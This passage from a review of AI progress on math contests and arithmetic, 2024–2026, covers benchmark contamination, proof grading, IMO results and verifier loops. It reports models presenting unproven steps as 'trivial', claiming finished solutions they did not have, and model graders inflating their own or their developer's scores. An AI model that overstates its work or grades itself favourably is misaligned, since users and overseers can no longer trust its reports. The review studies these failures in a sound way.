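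To look for contamination in older results, the team compared each model's scores on the 2024 and 2025 AIME, using human results to adjust for difficulty. All else equal, a model that scored as well as a student who beat 90% of contestants in 2025 should do the same on the 2024 exam. Many models scored higher than this on the 2024 exam, often by 10 to 20 percentage points. QwQ-Preview-32B, a model with published weights, scored about 40 points higher. The discrepancy was much smaller on HMMT, a harder and less famous university-run tournament.

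The method assumes that what makes an exam hard for students also makes it hard for models. That may not hold in any given year, and with 30 questions, a 10-point gap is only three questions. Contamination is still the more likely explanation, because HMMT, which is less widely copied, showed less inflation.

Contamination of this size is too small to account for the whole improvement. Subtracting 20 points from o1's 74.4% would still leave it at about 54%, against 9.3% for GPT-4o. R1-Zero scored only 15.6% at the start of reinforcement learning, despite anything its base model had memorised in pretraining. Reinforcement learning might still have helped the model retrieve answers it had half-remembered, so the AIME 2024 scores alone can't rule out some contribution from contamination.

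The 2025 contests provide more convincing evidence. Models released before September 2024, such as GPT-4o, scored below 10% on the February 2025 HMMT. Scores rose sharply with o1, which was released before the contest, and kept rising with later reasoning models.

### Results on the 2025 contests

By the autumn of 2025 the best models had correctly answered most of the questions in all four of MathArena's final-answer contests. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for selected models and, where available, the scores of the top 1% of human participants. BRUMO and CMIMC are run at Brown and Carnegie Mellon universities.

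| Model | AIME | HMMT | BRUMO | CMIMC | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 95.0 | 88.3 | 91.7 | 90.0 | 91.3 |
| Grok 4 Fast | 90.8 | 91.7 | 94.2 | 85.6 | 90.6 |
| GPT OSS 120B | 90.0 | 90.0 | 91.7 | 85.6 | 89.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | 91.7 | 90.0 | 95.8 | 75.6 | 88.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 87.5 | 82.5 | 90.0 | 58.1 | 79.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 84.2 | 67.5 | 90.8 | 66.9 | 77.3 |
| Top 1% of people | 84.4 | 66.8 | not available | not available | not available |

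GPT-5 scored 95.0% on the AIME less than a year after o1, reaching the threshold for a near-ceiling score. However, GPT-5 came out in August 2025, after all four contests. Its pretraining data ends before the contests took place, but later stages of training could have included their problems. Only earlier models, which scored lower, have results that are certain to be uncontaminated.

New contests can also include problems similar to older ones. Balunovic and colleagues used OpenAI's Deep Research, a tool that searches the web and writes reports, to look for earlier versions of the 2025 problems. It found similar problems online for 8 of the 30 AIME problems and one HMMT problem. Most were easy enough that strong models would probably have solved them anyway, and the team judges that they did not affect the overall results.

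The true margins of error are probably wider than the published ones. The team gives GPT-5's average a 95% confidence interval of plus or minus 2.4 points, which treats all 520 answers (four to each of 130 questions) as independent. But a model's four attempts at the same question tend to succeed or fail together. If they always did, the interval would be twice as wide. The ranking of the leading models would then be uncertain, but 90% would still be clearly higher than the scores below 10% from before September 2024.

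The same researchers also tested models on 20 recent problems from Project Euler, a website of mathematical puzzles that usually require a computer program. The models could run their own code up to 20 times per problem. GPT-5 solved 55%, Grok 4 solved 47.5% and Gemini 2.5 Pro solved 12.5%. These problems also have a single checkable answer, so a checkable answer did not guarantee near-ceiling scores in 2025, even when models could run code.

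## 2025 to 2026: from correct final answers to olympiad gold

The program that rewarded DeepSeek's R1 compared its final answer with a known one. It could not have graded proofs, because two correct proofs of the same theorem may have almost no sentences in common, and one false step can invalidate an otherwise convincing proof. Between 2024 and 2026, some developers had models write proofs in a formal language that software can check, while others trained models to judge proofs written in ordinary English. The formal approach won the first olympiad medal, a silver, but the gold medals went to models that wrote proofs in ordinary language.

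### The 2024 silver medal

At the 2024 IMO, Google DeepMind's AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 together solved four of the six problems and scored 28 points. That was one point below the gold cutoff (Moshkov, Ge and colleagues, 2026, *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold*).

AlphaProof worked in Lean, a programming language for mathematics. Lean accepts a proof only if every step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules, so a wrong proof fails however convincing it looks. Developers can therefore use Lean as a verifier in reinforcement learning, much as DeepSeek used known answers. AlphaGeometry paired a language model with a rule-based geometry engine. Moshkov and colleagues write that such systems depended on reliable checking to produce training data and to search through many possible proofs.

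The method required experts to translate the problems into a formal language and the proofs back out of it, as Luong and Lockhart describe. The computation took two to three days, while students have nine hours. Formal proof also remains hard for models outside contests. *Beyond Benchmarks* reports that in 2026 OpenAI's GPT-5.5 proved in Lean only 17% of a set of theorems from recent research papers, some of which might need thousands of lines of code.

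### Expert grading of the 2025 USAMO

Models such as o1 did well on the AIME by writing in ordinary language, so it was natural to test whether their written arguments held up. In *Proof or Bluff?*, Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025) ran the first such test on fresh olympiad problems, within hours of the release of the 2025 USAMO in March. They asked each model four times for a detailed proof of each of the six problems. Each of the four graders had been on a national IMO team or had reached the final stage of selection for one. Two graders independently marked each solution, using a scheme that the researchers built from solutions they had verified.

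The first problem shows why a program could not do the marking. The task is to prove that, for any positive integers k and d, all digits of nᵏ in base 2n exceed d once the odd number n is large enough. When k is 2, the two digits are (n − 1)/2 and n, which both grow with n. For example, 7² = 49 = 3 × 14 + 7, so its digits in base 14 are 3 and 7. A model can check k = 2 and k = 3 this way and see the pattern, but it earns little credit without a proof that covers every k.

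The table gives each model's average score from the human graders, out of 7 per problem and 42 in total. The last two columns show the totals when two OpenAI models, o4-mini and o3-mini, graded the same solutions.

| Model | Problem 1 | Problem 4 | Total, human graders | Total, o4-mini as grader | Total, o3-mini as grader |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, May 2025 version | 7.0 | 5.3 | 12.6 | 12.0 | 18.4 |
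| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 6.5 | 3.5 | 10.3 | 13.8 | 19.6 |
| o3 | 4.0 | 4.4 | 9.1 | 13.2 | 20.4 |
| o4-mini | 6.3 | 1.8 | 8.0 | 15.9 | 21.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1, original | 0.5 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 6.4 | 19.3 |
| Grok 3 | 2.0 | 0.0 | 2.0 | 5.1 | 15.1 |
| Gemini Flash-Thinking | 1.5 | 0.0 | 1.8 | 4.4 | 10.5 |
| Claude 3.7 | 0.5 | 0.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 19.0 |
| QwQ | 1.2 | 0.0 | 1.2 | 7.1 | 23.8 |
| o1-pro | 0.5 | 0.0 | 1.2 | 12.8 | 19.3 |
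| o3-mini | 0.5 | 0.0 | 0.9 | 11.1 | 19.5 |

The best model reached 30% of the available points, and seven of the eleven stayed below 5%. Those seven wrote 168 solutions between them, and only one, by Grok 3 on Problem 1, got full marks. Nearly all the points came from Problems 1 and 4, the two easiest. OpenAI's o1-pro scored 1.2 points at a cost of $228, although o1 had answered about three quarters of the 2024 AIME questions correctly.

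The starting score depends on which models one counts. Petrov and colleagues list Gemini 2.5 Pro, which scored about 25%, as available before the problems came out. *Beyond Benchmarks*, from the same group, reports that the best model released before the contest scored just under 5%, which is consistent with the original R1's score. The group tested the four strongest models after the first round of grading, so the graders could sometimes tell which model had written a solution.

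Flawed logic was the most common error. Models also treated steps that needed proof as obvious, and o3-mini often labelled a crucial step "trivial" instead of proving it. Most models tried the same wrong approach in all four attempts. Calculation was much less of a problem. The models generally handled long algebra well without a calculator, and the May version of R1 made no critical arithmetic mistakes. Students usually know when they cannot solve a problem, but the models nearly always presented a finished solution. The only exceptions were two attempts at Problem 2 in which o3 wrote that it had no rigorous proof.

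Some of the errors look like habits that help when only the final answer counts. Models often checked a few small cases and asserted that the pattern held in general. QwQ, an open model, correctly worked out that the answer to Problem 5 was all even numbers, then put just "2" in a box. Training that rewards a single boxed answer may have taught it to do that. Petrov and colleagues concluded that methods such as GRPO might be insufficient for tasks that need careful logic. They had not tested a model trained on the quality of its arguments, so their evidence supports only the narrower claim that rewarding final answers does not teach a model to justify them.

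Unreliable grading by models stood in the way of such training, as the last two columns of the table show. Petrov and colleagues gave the grading models a correct solution, the marking scheme and an example of a marked answer, but o3-mini still awarded its own solutions 19.5 points when the experts had given 0.9. The scores from o4-mini were closer to the experts', but it gave OpenAI's models 41% more points than it should have relative to the others. Using either model's scores as a reward would have trained models to write wrong proofs that look right.

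### Gold at the 2025 IMO

Four months later, Google and OpenAI each announced that a model had scored 35 of 42 points at the IMO. Gemini Deep Think and OpenAI's unreleased model both solved Problems 1 to 5 completely and scored no points on Problem 6. They wrote their solutions in ordinary language, without tools or internet access, within the contest's two sessions of four and a half hours each.

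Google entered officially, and the IMO's coordinators marked its proofs by the criteria they used for students. OpenAI did not enter, according to Axios' *Google and OpenAI are vying for top AI mathlete* (2025). According to company statements collected in Willison's *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad* (2025), three former IMO medallists marked each of OpenAI's proofs independently and settled the scores by unanimous agreement. OpenAI also published the proofs so that mathematicians could check them. In a second post, Willison quotes Noam Brown of OpenAI as saying that the IMO had invited the company to a contest for systems that use Lean, but the company had declined because it was working on ordinary language.

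The official marking covered only the proofs. Gregor Dolinar, the IMO's president, cautioned that the organisers could not verify how much computing power the models had used or whether people had helped them, according to an AFP report in the Himalaya Times (2025). The forum post *a brief perspective from an imo coordinator* also raises concerns about scientific validity and transparency, since nobody had explained what certifying an AI result would involve. The IMO publishes a student's marks even when the student scores zero on a problem, but a company can withhold a poor result.

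Problem 6 was also very hard for people. Willison notes that only 6 of 630 contestants got full marks on it, and only 55 others got any points.

Google had plainly targeted the contest, using curated solutions and hints about IMO problems. Alexander Wei of OpenAI attributed his company's success to general-purpose reinforcement learning and more computation when answering, and Brown said that the model was not built for the IMO. Brown described new techniques for tasks that are hard to verify, and called the IMO a good test of them because its proofs run to several pages and take experts hours to grade.

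OpenAI has not published the method, so outsiders cannot check how general it was. Even if it was general, OpenAI was by its own account trying to fix a specific, known weakness. It wanted to train models on work that no simple program can mark, such as olympiad proofs. Google's system was also less specialised than its training suggests. Thang Luong, who led the work, told Axios that it was very close to the main Gemini model.

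### Where success stopped in 2025

Epoch AI compared these results with earlier ones by putting contest problems on a common difficulty scale. The scale combines ratings of whole contests by Art of Problem Solving, a company that prepares students for competitions, with ratings of individual olympiad problems by Evan Chen, a coach of the US team. The table covers only 2025 contests and shows how models had done by the time of GPT-5.

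| Rating | Problems | Results |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 5 | AIME questions 1 to 13 | Several models scored above 95% at each rating |
| 6 | AIME questions 14 and 15 | GPT-5 scored 69% and solved every problem in at least one of four attempts |
| 7 | Easier USAMO and IMO problems | Public models had solved each of the five tested at least once; the gold-level systems solved all three from the IMO |
| 8 | Harder USAMO and IMO problems | The gold-level systems solved both from the IMO; xAI reported that Grok 4 Heavy solved both from the USAMO |
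| 9 | Hardest USAMO and IMO problems | No model had solved either problem |

The best public models could solve problems rated 6 and 7, but not every time. Epoch AI calls this a lack of reliability. The gold-level systems solved all three IMO problems rated 7 in their only attempt, which Epoch AI takes as a sign that newer techniques could make models reliable. No attempt at a problem rated 9 had produced a solution.

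Only two problems had that top rating, so Epoch AI added two from the 2024 IMO with answers that are easy to check. It ran the public version of Deep Think ten times on each. Google reported that this version scored 61% on the 2025 IMO problems, compared with 83% for the version that won gold. It solved neither of the added problems, although one was rated 8. Ten failures don't show that a model can't solve a problem, since a model that succeeded in a quarter of its attempts would still fail ten times in a row about 6% of the time. With three problems rated 9, the scale showed where models had stopped in 2025, but not how far they were from a solution.

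### How proofs became trainable

When a model solves a problem only some of the time, developers can have it try many times and keep the best attempt. Google did this with Minerva in 2022 by taking the most common final answer. Voting doesn't work for proofs, because even correct proofs of the same problem are rarely identical, so a person or a model has to read them and decide which one is right.

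Suppose a model writes a correct proof in 2% of its attempts. In 384 attempts it will produce about eight correct proofs, and the chance that it produces none is less than one in 2,000. But a student or company can submit only one proof, so the correct proofs are useful only if a verifier can tell them apart from the roughly 376 wrong attempts.

Model verifiers improved a good deal within a year of the failed attempt by Petrov and colleagues. To grade solutions to the 2026 USAMO, the MathArena team used a jury of three models, then had people review every solution. The table compares each judge's scores with the final scores, in percent.

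| Model that wrote the proofs | After human review | GPT-5.4 as judge | Claude Opus 4.6 as judge | Gemini 3.1 Pro as judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 95.2 | 95.8 | 95.8 | 95.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 74.4 | 74.4 | 80.4 | 85.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 47.0 | 47.0 | 58.9 | 66.1 |

The worst judge here inflated a score by a factor of about 1.4, compared with 22 the year before. The people reviewing the solutions could start from the jury's marks, which may have brought their own marks closer to the jury's. *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (2026) also tests graders, using IMO-GradingBench, a set of 1,000 candidate proofs with expert marks. It finds that a verifier doesn't need to be a strong model to decide whether a proof passes, as long as it has a correct solution to compare against.

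Nobody has a correct solution during a contest, so a system that competes needs a verifier that works without one. Developers combined such a verifier with a model that writes proofs, in a loop of three steps:

1. The model writes many candidate proofs.
2. A verifier scores each one and describes its errors.
3. The model revises the best candidates using those descriptions, and the loop repeats until the verifier accepts a proof or the time runs out.

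Moshkov and colleagues credit Huang and Yang with showing in September 2025 that a loop of checking and revision could reach gold level at the IMO using models that were already public. If so, those models had trailed the gold-level systems partly because they lacked this process, which the loop added without further training.

A verifier can also supply the reward in training. DeepSeekMath-V2, which DeepSeek released in late 2025, trained one model to write proofs, another to verify them, and a meta-verifier to judge whether the verifier's assessments are sound. The meta-verifier matters because a verifier can give a flawed proof a low score for the wrong reason, for example by faulting a correct step and missing the false one. Revising the proof to address that criticism would not fix the error.

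The MathArena team later ran another DeepSeek model, V3.2-Speciale, with DeepSeekMath-V2's search procedure on the 2025 Putnam, a contest for undergraduates. *Beyond Benchmarks* reports that the official jury gave the model 86%, which would have placed it among the top three human contestants.

### NVIDIA's open recipe

Google and OpenAI said little about how they trained their systems. NVIDIA published its models, training data, code and costs, so Moshkov and colleagues' report shows in detail how one developer got a language model to write olympiad proofs. They began with Nemotron 3 Ultra, a general-purpose model with 550 billion parameters, and made two specialized models from it.

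The team trained the first specialist by fine-tuning it on worked examples. They took 15,879 hard problems from a collection based on Art of Problem Solving's site and had a DeepSeek model, V4-Pro, attempt each one several times and revise failed attempts up to three times. The same pipeline produced written judgments of the proofs, with a score of 0, 0.5 or 1, and judgments of those judgments. Removing incomplete or badly formed text left 414,890 examples. Most of them were assessments of arguments, of which 236,360 (57% of all examples) were judgments of proofs and 52,016 were judgments of how reliable other judgments were. The rest were 58,543 first attempts at a proof and 67,971 revisions.

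The team trained the second specialist by reinforcement learning on 9,597 problems. They kept only problems that the general model solved in one to three of four attempts, because this kind of training needs both successes and failures to compare. Another DeepSeek model judged the attempts. The team mostly followed DeepSeekMath-V2's reward design but dropped the extra reward for how well the model assesses its own proof.

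During the contest, the general model and the two specialists each wrote 16 proofs from each of eight prompts, for a total of 384 first-round attempts per problem. The prompts suggested different strategies, such as proving smaller results first or looking for a counterexample. Each specialist then judged every proof eight times, and the system accepted a proof only if all 16 judgments gave it the full score. If no proof passed, the system took up to 16 of the best candidates, attached up to eight critiques to each and had the three models write 192 revisions. This could go on for eight rounds. Up to three finalists then went to a second panel, which marked each one 48 times on the IMO's scale of 0 to 7, and the system submitted the proof with the highest average.

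This strict rule rejects most good proofs. Moshkov and colleagues tested the judges on 300 proofs from practice problems and treated the marks of a separate jury of GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8 as correct. The table shows how often, in percent, each rule made each kind of mistake.

| Judges | Full scores needed to accept | Wrong proofs accepted | Correct proofs rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
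| General model | 8 of 8 | 31.6 | 22.8 |
| Reinforcement-learning specialist | 8 of 8 | 12.4 | 64.2 |
| Fine-tuned specialist | 8 of 8 | 4.5 | 69.1 |
| Both specialists, as used at the IMO | 16 of 16 | 1.1 | 81.3 |
| Both specialists | 14 of 16 | 17.0 | 59.4 |
| Both specialists | 12 of 16 | 25.4 | 30.9 |

Requiring a full score from all sixteen judgments is strict. If each judgment gave a correct proof the full score nine times out of ten, independently of the others, the proof would pass only 18.5% of the time, which is almost exactly the rate in the table. The team accepted this because accepting a wrong proof is worse than rejecting a correct one. A rejected correct proof stays near the top of the pool and can still be selected later, but accepting a wrong proof ends the search for that problem, and no later stage writes a new one.

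The panel accepted only 25 of the 300 proofs. The jury gave 23 of them full marks, one 6 points, and one zero. The proof that got zero relied on a false claim about symmetry, and a counterexample refuted its answer. All 24 judgments, including eight from the general model, had given it full marks, so the panel's errors were not random, and a larger panel of the same models would not have caught it.

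At the 2026 IMO, the official graders gave NVIDIA's system 30 points, one above the gold cutoff. Four of its proofs earned full marks, and those for Problems 3 and 6 earned one point each. The system found all six submitted proofs within 100 minutes and made no further progress before the deadline. The run generated about 2.3 billion tokens and used about 4,800 GPU-hours (a GPU-hour is one hour of work by a single specialised chip).

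The system's own verifiers had estimated a score of about 32, and the separate jury of three outside models that marked the proofs after the contest gave nearly the same score. The whole difference from the official score came from Problems 3 and 6, where both groups of models credited arguments that the official graders found almost worthless. The other four problems earned 28 points, and the models gave the two failed proofs about four points in total, roughly two more than the graders did. The gap is small, but two sets of models from different companies made the same mistake, which Moshkov and colleagues call a shared blind spot. This mistake also weakens the table above, which treats the outside jury's marks as correct.

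The search continued after the contest and, eight hours and 25 minutes in, found a better proof for Problem 6. Independent mathematicians working without the official marking scheme gave the proof 4 of 7 points. The search did not improve the result on Problem 3.

The team's practice tests show how much the loop and the training each contributed. On 30 problems worth 210 points in total, the general model running the loop alone had accepted proofs for 5 problems after one round and 23 after eight. Its final submissions scored 162. The reinforcement-learning specialist scored 180, and all three models together scored 188. The comparison probably favors the specialists, because the team used the general model's results to choose the problems and included ten that it had failed to solve.

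Adding a second model also helped more than running the first one more times. In the first round, doubling the reinforcement-learning specialist's attempts from 128 to 256 raised the score of its best proofs from 135 to 139. Using about the same number of tokens on 64 attempts by the fine-tuned specialist raised the score to 159, because that model solved problems the other could not.

### The state of proof contests in 2026

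In March 2026 the MathArena team tested models on the new USAMO, a year after most had failed on the 2025 contest. GPT-5.4 scored 95.2%, and GPT-5.5, released in April, scored 98.2%, losing less than one of the 42 points. Other models were well behind. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 74.4%, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the best open model, scored 60.7%. *Beyond Benchmarks* adds that the human judges found GPT-5.4's proofs easier to follow than those of other models, while the open model Qwen3.5 often left out important details. By the 95% threshold, the weakness had collapsed within about a year for the strongest models but not for the rest, though one six-problem contest is too small a sample to rule out a bad year.

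Several systems then claimed full marks at the IMO in July, but different people and programs had done the marking.

| System | Points | Who marked the proofs |
|---|---|---|
| RedNote's dots-note-3.0 | 42 | IMO organisers, according to the company |
| Huawei's Celia | 42 | IMO organisers, according to press reports |
| Models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Axiom Math and Moonshot AI | 42 each | Software agents based on Claude |
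| Claude Fable 5 | 42 | A different AI model; three past medallists reviewed its audits |
| NVIDIA's Nemotron system | 30 | IMO graders, according to NVIDIA |

RedNote said that no language model had previously achieved a perfect score under the IMO's official process, according to an AFP report in The Standard. The companies received the problems only after the students had finished and had to submit their answers within a time limit. According to Asharq Al-Awsat's *نموذجا ذكاء اصطناعي صينيان يحلّان مسائل أولمبياد الرياضيات بلا خطأ* (2026), RedNote said the rules barred people from giving hints, editing answers or choosing among several solutions. The newspaper also reports that neither company has published enough to compare the size of their models, their computing power or their number of attempts. In the student contest, seven of 666 contestants got full marks.

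The evidence for RedNote is somewhat stronger than for Huawei, whose quoted statement describes Celia's abilities but doesn't mention who marked its proofs. *Premieră mondială* (Jurnalul, 2026), a Romanian newspaper article, states that the IMO marked both systems' proofs. The International Mathematical Olympiad's (2026) news page covered the closing ceremony on 20 July and the Fields Medals four days later, but listed nothing about the AI entries, so the claims rest on the companies and the press. NVIDIA's result lends them some support. Its system got only one point on each of two problems, so the official graders were evidently willing to mark AI proofs harshly.

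The other perfect scores are less certain. Deedy Das, a partner at the investment firm Menlo Ventures, gave the problems to four models and announced that all of them had scored 42. He concluded that AI had moved "well past IMO math". Jurnalul reports that the grading agents were based on Claude, which is made by one of the companies whose models he was testing. AI judges also overrated NVIDIA's proofs on the two hardest problems, which separate a score of 28 from 42.

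*AutoFyn Technical Report* (2026) describes a more careful test of five models on the problems, run partly to evaluate the researchers' own software for managing long tasks. They gave full credit only for complete arguments, had a different model audit each proof, and asked three past IMO medallists to review the audits. Claude Fable 5 solved all six problems, both with the researchers' software and with its developer's. The researchers' software also helped weaker models a lot. It raised the score of GLM 5.2, an open model, from 20.7 to 32.0 points, enough for gold, with no change to the model itself. But the weaker models did not solve Problem 3 in any of 18 runs, and NVIDIA's system also failed on it, so better software alone has not closed the gap on the hardest problems.

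Testers have turned to harder material, starting with FrontierMath, a private set of very difficult problems with checkable answers. In September 2026, however, the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI reported that Epoch AI had declared even FrontierMath's hardest tier saturated. In June 2026, *Humans outperform AI at this highly rigorous mathematics test* (Castelvecchi, 2026) reported that the best AI system scored 6 on First Proof, a set of ten previously unseen problems, and fell short of top mathematicians.

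## 2025 to 2026: what remains of the arithmetic and letter-counting failures

GPT-5 answered 95% of the 2025 AIME questions correctly, but it still made mistakes when adding two long numbers. On the day of its release, ChatGPT users found that it counted three b's in "blueberry". Developers have partly fixed these older weaknesses and partly worked around them. Models have improved at answering immediately and improved much more when they write out their steps, and running code removes most of the remaining arithmetic errors.

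Most of the results below come from models released in 2024 and 2025. As of October 2026, no published multiplication test seems to name a model released since mid-2026, and no letter-counting scores have surfaced for the newest flagship models.

### Multiplication in a single pass

In 2023, GPT-4 got only 4% of products of two four-digit numbers right without written steps. In July 2026, Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (*Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*, 2026) tested 13 models, up to Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5, on problems that included the same kind of multiplication, also without written steps. The open model Qwen3.5-397B got 90.6% of the products right with ten solved examples in its prompt, but it scored close to 0% on problems that chained five to seven operations.

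The score also depends on text unrelated to the question. Baherwani and colleagues inserted a fixed sequence before the answer, such as a list of animals or the Fibonacci numbers. On their three tasks, which included multiplication, this raised some models' accuracy by up to 13 percentage points and lowered others'. Extra tokens give a model more positions at which to compute before it answers, but that can't fully explain the gain, which persisted in one multiplication test when the researchers kept the inserted tokens from receiving any information from the question.

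Small models make a different kind of error. Bolton, Tilaye and Day (2026), in *Close enough?*, gave several of them 16,991 multiplication problems. When small Qwen models got one of the lower digits wrong, they usually still got its parity (odd or even) right, for example by writing a 6 instead of a 4. Errors in the higher digits were more often off by one, as when a carry is missed. The models seem to compute a digit's parity more reliably than the digit itself.

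### Long multiplication with written steps

*Beyond Accuracy* (Patil, Kumar and colleagues, April 2026) tested seven models on multiplication, telling them to work step by step. The factors had 1, 2, 4, 6, 8 or 15 digits, with 50 problems at each length. The smaller models broke down at four digits. The stronger ones stayed above 50% accuracy through eight digits, with GPT-4o Mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku at 100%. All seven failed at 15 digits. They were ordinary instruction-tuned models, all older than GPT-5, so the test does not show how many digits a recent reasoning model could handle.

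Patil and colleagues also marked generously, accepting any answer within 0.5% of the correct one. Under that rule, 41,830,115 would pass as the product of 8331 and 5015, even though the true product is 41,779,965 and five of the eight digits are wrong. A score of 100% at eight digits therefore shows only that a model got the size and the leading digits right, not that its products were exact.

The simplest explanation of the length limit, as with o1, is that small errors accumulate. Two n-digit numbers take n² single-digit products. If a model gets each one right with probability q, independently of the others, it gets all of them right with probability

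P = q^(n²)

| Digits in each factor | Single-digit products | All correct at 99% per step | All correct at 99.9% per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 16 | 85% | 98% |
| 8 | 64 | 53% | 94% |
| 15 | 225 | 10% | 80% |
| 30 | 900 | 0.01% | 41% |

Cutting the error rate per step by a factor of ten turns a 15-digit multiplication from a near-certain failure into a likely success. Multiplying two n-digit numbers takes more than n² steps, since the model must also add the partial products and carry.

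The accuracy of the two best models in the test fell much faster than this formula predicts. A score of 50 out of 50 at eight digits suggests a true success rate of at least about 94%, which requires about 99.9% accuracy per step. At that accuracy, the formula predicts a success rate of about 80% at 15 digits, but both models scored zero. The generous marking makes this more puzzling, because a slip in a lower column changes the answer by far less than 0.5%. An answer that is off by more than 0.5% probably has the wrong number of digits or a misplaced row in the working.

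Another of Patil and colleagues' tests suggests one place where long multiplication might go wrong. Seven models, from the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 to the 235-billion-parameter Qwen3, had to add up lists of single-digit products, such as 6×7 + 5×3 + 8×4. All seven were right every time with up to 12 products, and all failed with 30. The widest column has eight such products when multiplying two eight-digit numbers and 15 when multiplying two 15-digit numbers. The models may therefore fail at adding up the columns before they fail at the single-digit products.

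Patil and colleagues conclude that transformers of any size have a hard limit on how many results they can hold at once. Their evidence supports a shared limit only for the seven models they tested, under the prompt they used. A model that kept a running total in its written steps would never have to hold 30 results at once, and they did not test models trained to reason at length.

### Long addition

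Adding two numbers takes one step per column, so the limit comes at much greater lengths. In November 2025, Hou, Zhou and colleagues measured it with all tools switched off (*A Quantitative Study of Sustained Focus in Large Language Models*). They put ten problems in each prompt, usually tested 100 problems at each length, and estimated the length at which half of a model's answers were correct. They did the same for a simpler task with no carries, in which the model replaces each letter of a string with the next one in a 13-letter alphabet.

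| Model | Addition: digits per number at 50% accuracy | Letter replacement: letters at 50% accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 344 | 21 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 244 | 16 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 79 | 10 |
| Grok 4 | 73 | 55 |
| GPT-5 | not tested | 167 |

These are large gains over 2020, when GPT-3 got fewer than one in ten five-digit sums right. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 could add numbers more than ten times as long as the strings they could handle in the easier letter task. Models have probably seen far more sums than shifted letters in training, and random letters split into tokens less regularly than digits do.

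If errors were independent and occurred at a fixed rate per step, accuracy would fall exponentially as problems got longer. That curve fit none of the 19 combinations of model and task tested. Accuracy stayed near 100% for short problems and then dropped more steeply than the curve allows, so the error rate per step must rise with length. The step-error table above therefore overstates accuracy on long problems. Wanda Hou and colleagues describe the pattern with a model from the physics of magnets, but they leave open what causes it inside the network.

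Splitting a long problem across prompts delays the drop in accuracy. On a quantum physics task that multiplies strings of symbols one position at a time, Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy fell to 50% at about 80 symbols. When the researchers divided each problem between two prompts and had the model combine the results, accuracy fell to 50% at 136 symbols, and with three prompts, it did so at 155.

In *AI-rithmetic*, Bie, Dick and colleagues at Google (2026) studied the mistakes models make in addition. They asked models including Claude Opus 4.1, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro to add two numbers of up to 100 digits and give only the answer, with 100 sums at each length. Without code, every model's accuracy fell well below 100% as the numbers grew, and most already made some errors at 20 digits. The prompt does not stop a reasoning model from working in hidden steps before it replies, so these scores do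 not cleanly measure either immediate answers or written steps.

Two kinds of error explained 92.4% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's mistakes, 87.9% of Claude Opus 4.1's and 62.9% of GPT-5's:

- In a misalignment, the model adds the numbers with one of them shifted sideways. The correct sum of 555,555 and 123,456 is 679,011, but a model that shifts the first number one place to the left gets 5,679,006.
- In a close carry error, the model misjudges a column that only just carries or only just fails to. In 10 + 19, the ones column adds up to 9, so nothing carries and the answer is 29. A model that writes from the left may expect a carry and begin with a 3.

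GPT-5, OpenAI's flagship model of August 2025, mostly made misalignment errors, and it did better when the length of the numbers was a multiple of three. Its tokenizer still groups digits in threes from the left, which Singh and Strouse had blamed for GPT-3.5's addition errors. Only the number length at which this caused many errors had changed.

Bie and colleagues also found that close carry errors were roughly independent, with each near miss about equally likely to go wrong. About 19% of the columns in a random sum are near misses, so a sum of two 100-digit numbers has about 19 of them. A model that got 1% of these wrong would make no close carry errors in about 83% of such sums. This is compatible with the steeper drop that Wanda Hou and colleagues measured, because their curves include errors of every kind, including shifts that spoil the whole answer.

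### Arithmetic with tools

Bie and colleagues also tested Gemini 2.5 Pro with code execution. It usually wrote a short Python script, and it was the only system whose accuracy did not fall significantly as the numbers grew longer. Its few errors came when it did not use the tool or copied the result incorrectly.

A tool can help even when it does no arithmetic. Malach, Saremi and colleagues (2025), in *To Infinity and Beyond*, trained models on worked additions of up to five digits, using an external memory that the models could read and write one piece at a time. One of them, Mamba, which has a fixed amount of internal memory, then added numbers of up to 1,000 digits. The rule for adding a column was easy to learn from short examples, and the external memory kept track of the model's place. Malach and colleagues wrote the training examples to demonstrate this procedure, so the result does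 not show that a chatbot given a notepad would work it out by itself.

Bie and colleagues expect that tools or extra training could fix the failures on these sums, but they argue that patching each weakness as somebody finds it is not a viable way to build dependable general systems. They worry about the next simple task that a model fails and that nobody has supplied a tool for.

### The GPT-5 miscounts

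OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025. That evening, a user posted an answer in which the chatbot counted three b's in "blueberry", which has two. Sherwood News reported the post, and also that GPT-5 had included Indiana and Illinois when another user asked for all US states with an R in their names.

Part of the explanation is probably how the product chose a model for each question. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), a fast model answered most questions, a slower reasoning model handled harder ones, and a router chose between them. The choice depended on how complex the conversation was, whether it needed tools, and whether the user had asked for careful thought, for example by writing "think hard about this". Users who reached their usage limits got smaller versions of both models.

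A question about the letters in a berry's name looks easy, so the router was unlikely to send it to the reasoning model. The fast model then answered without the written steps that make letter counting reliable. ChatGPT had been able to run Python since 2023, but that does not help when the system classifies the question as too simple to need it.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote the day after launch that the router had also been out of action for part of launch day, which made GPT-5 seem "way dumber" (Willison, 2025). OpenAI later said it had fixed the routing (Fortune, 2025). Jiaxuan You, a computer scientist who has studied such systems, told Fortune he believed the router sometimes sent parts of one question to different models, though he could not confirm it.

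The screenshots do not show which model answered, so the link between the router and "blueberry" is an inference. It fits the inconsistent results users got when they asked the same question. A working router would have hidden the weakness more often, but the fast model would still have had it.

### Letter counting as a measured skill

*Character Information in Language Models* (2026) shows that letter-counting scores can be misleading when a model can guess the count without checking the letters. In the study's first set of words, only long words contained a letter three times, and about half of the questions whose answer was three asked about the letter e. Simple guessing rules based on such clues scored 61%, and only 2 of 16 models did better.

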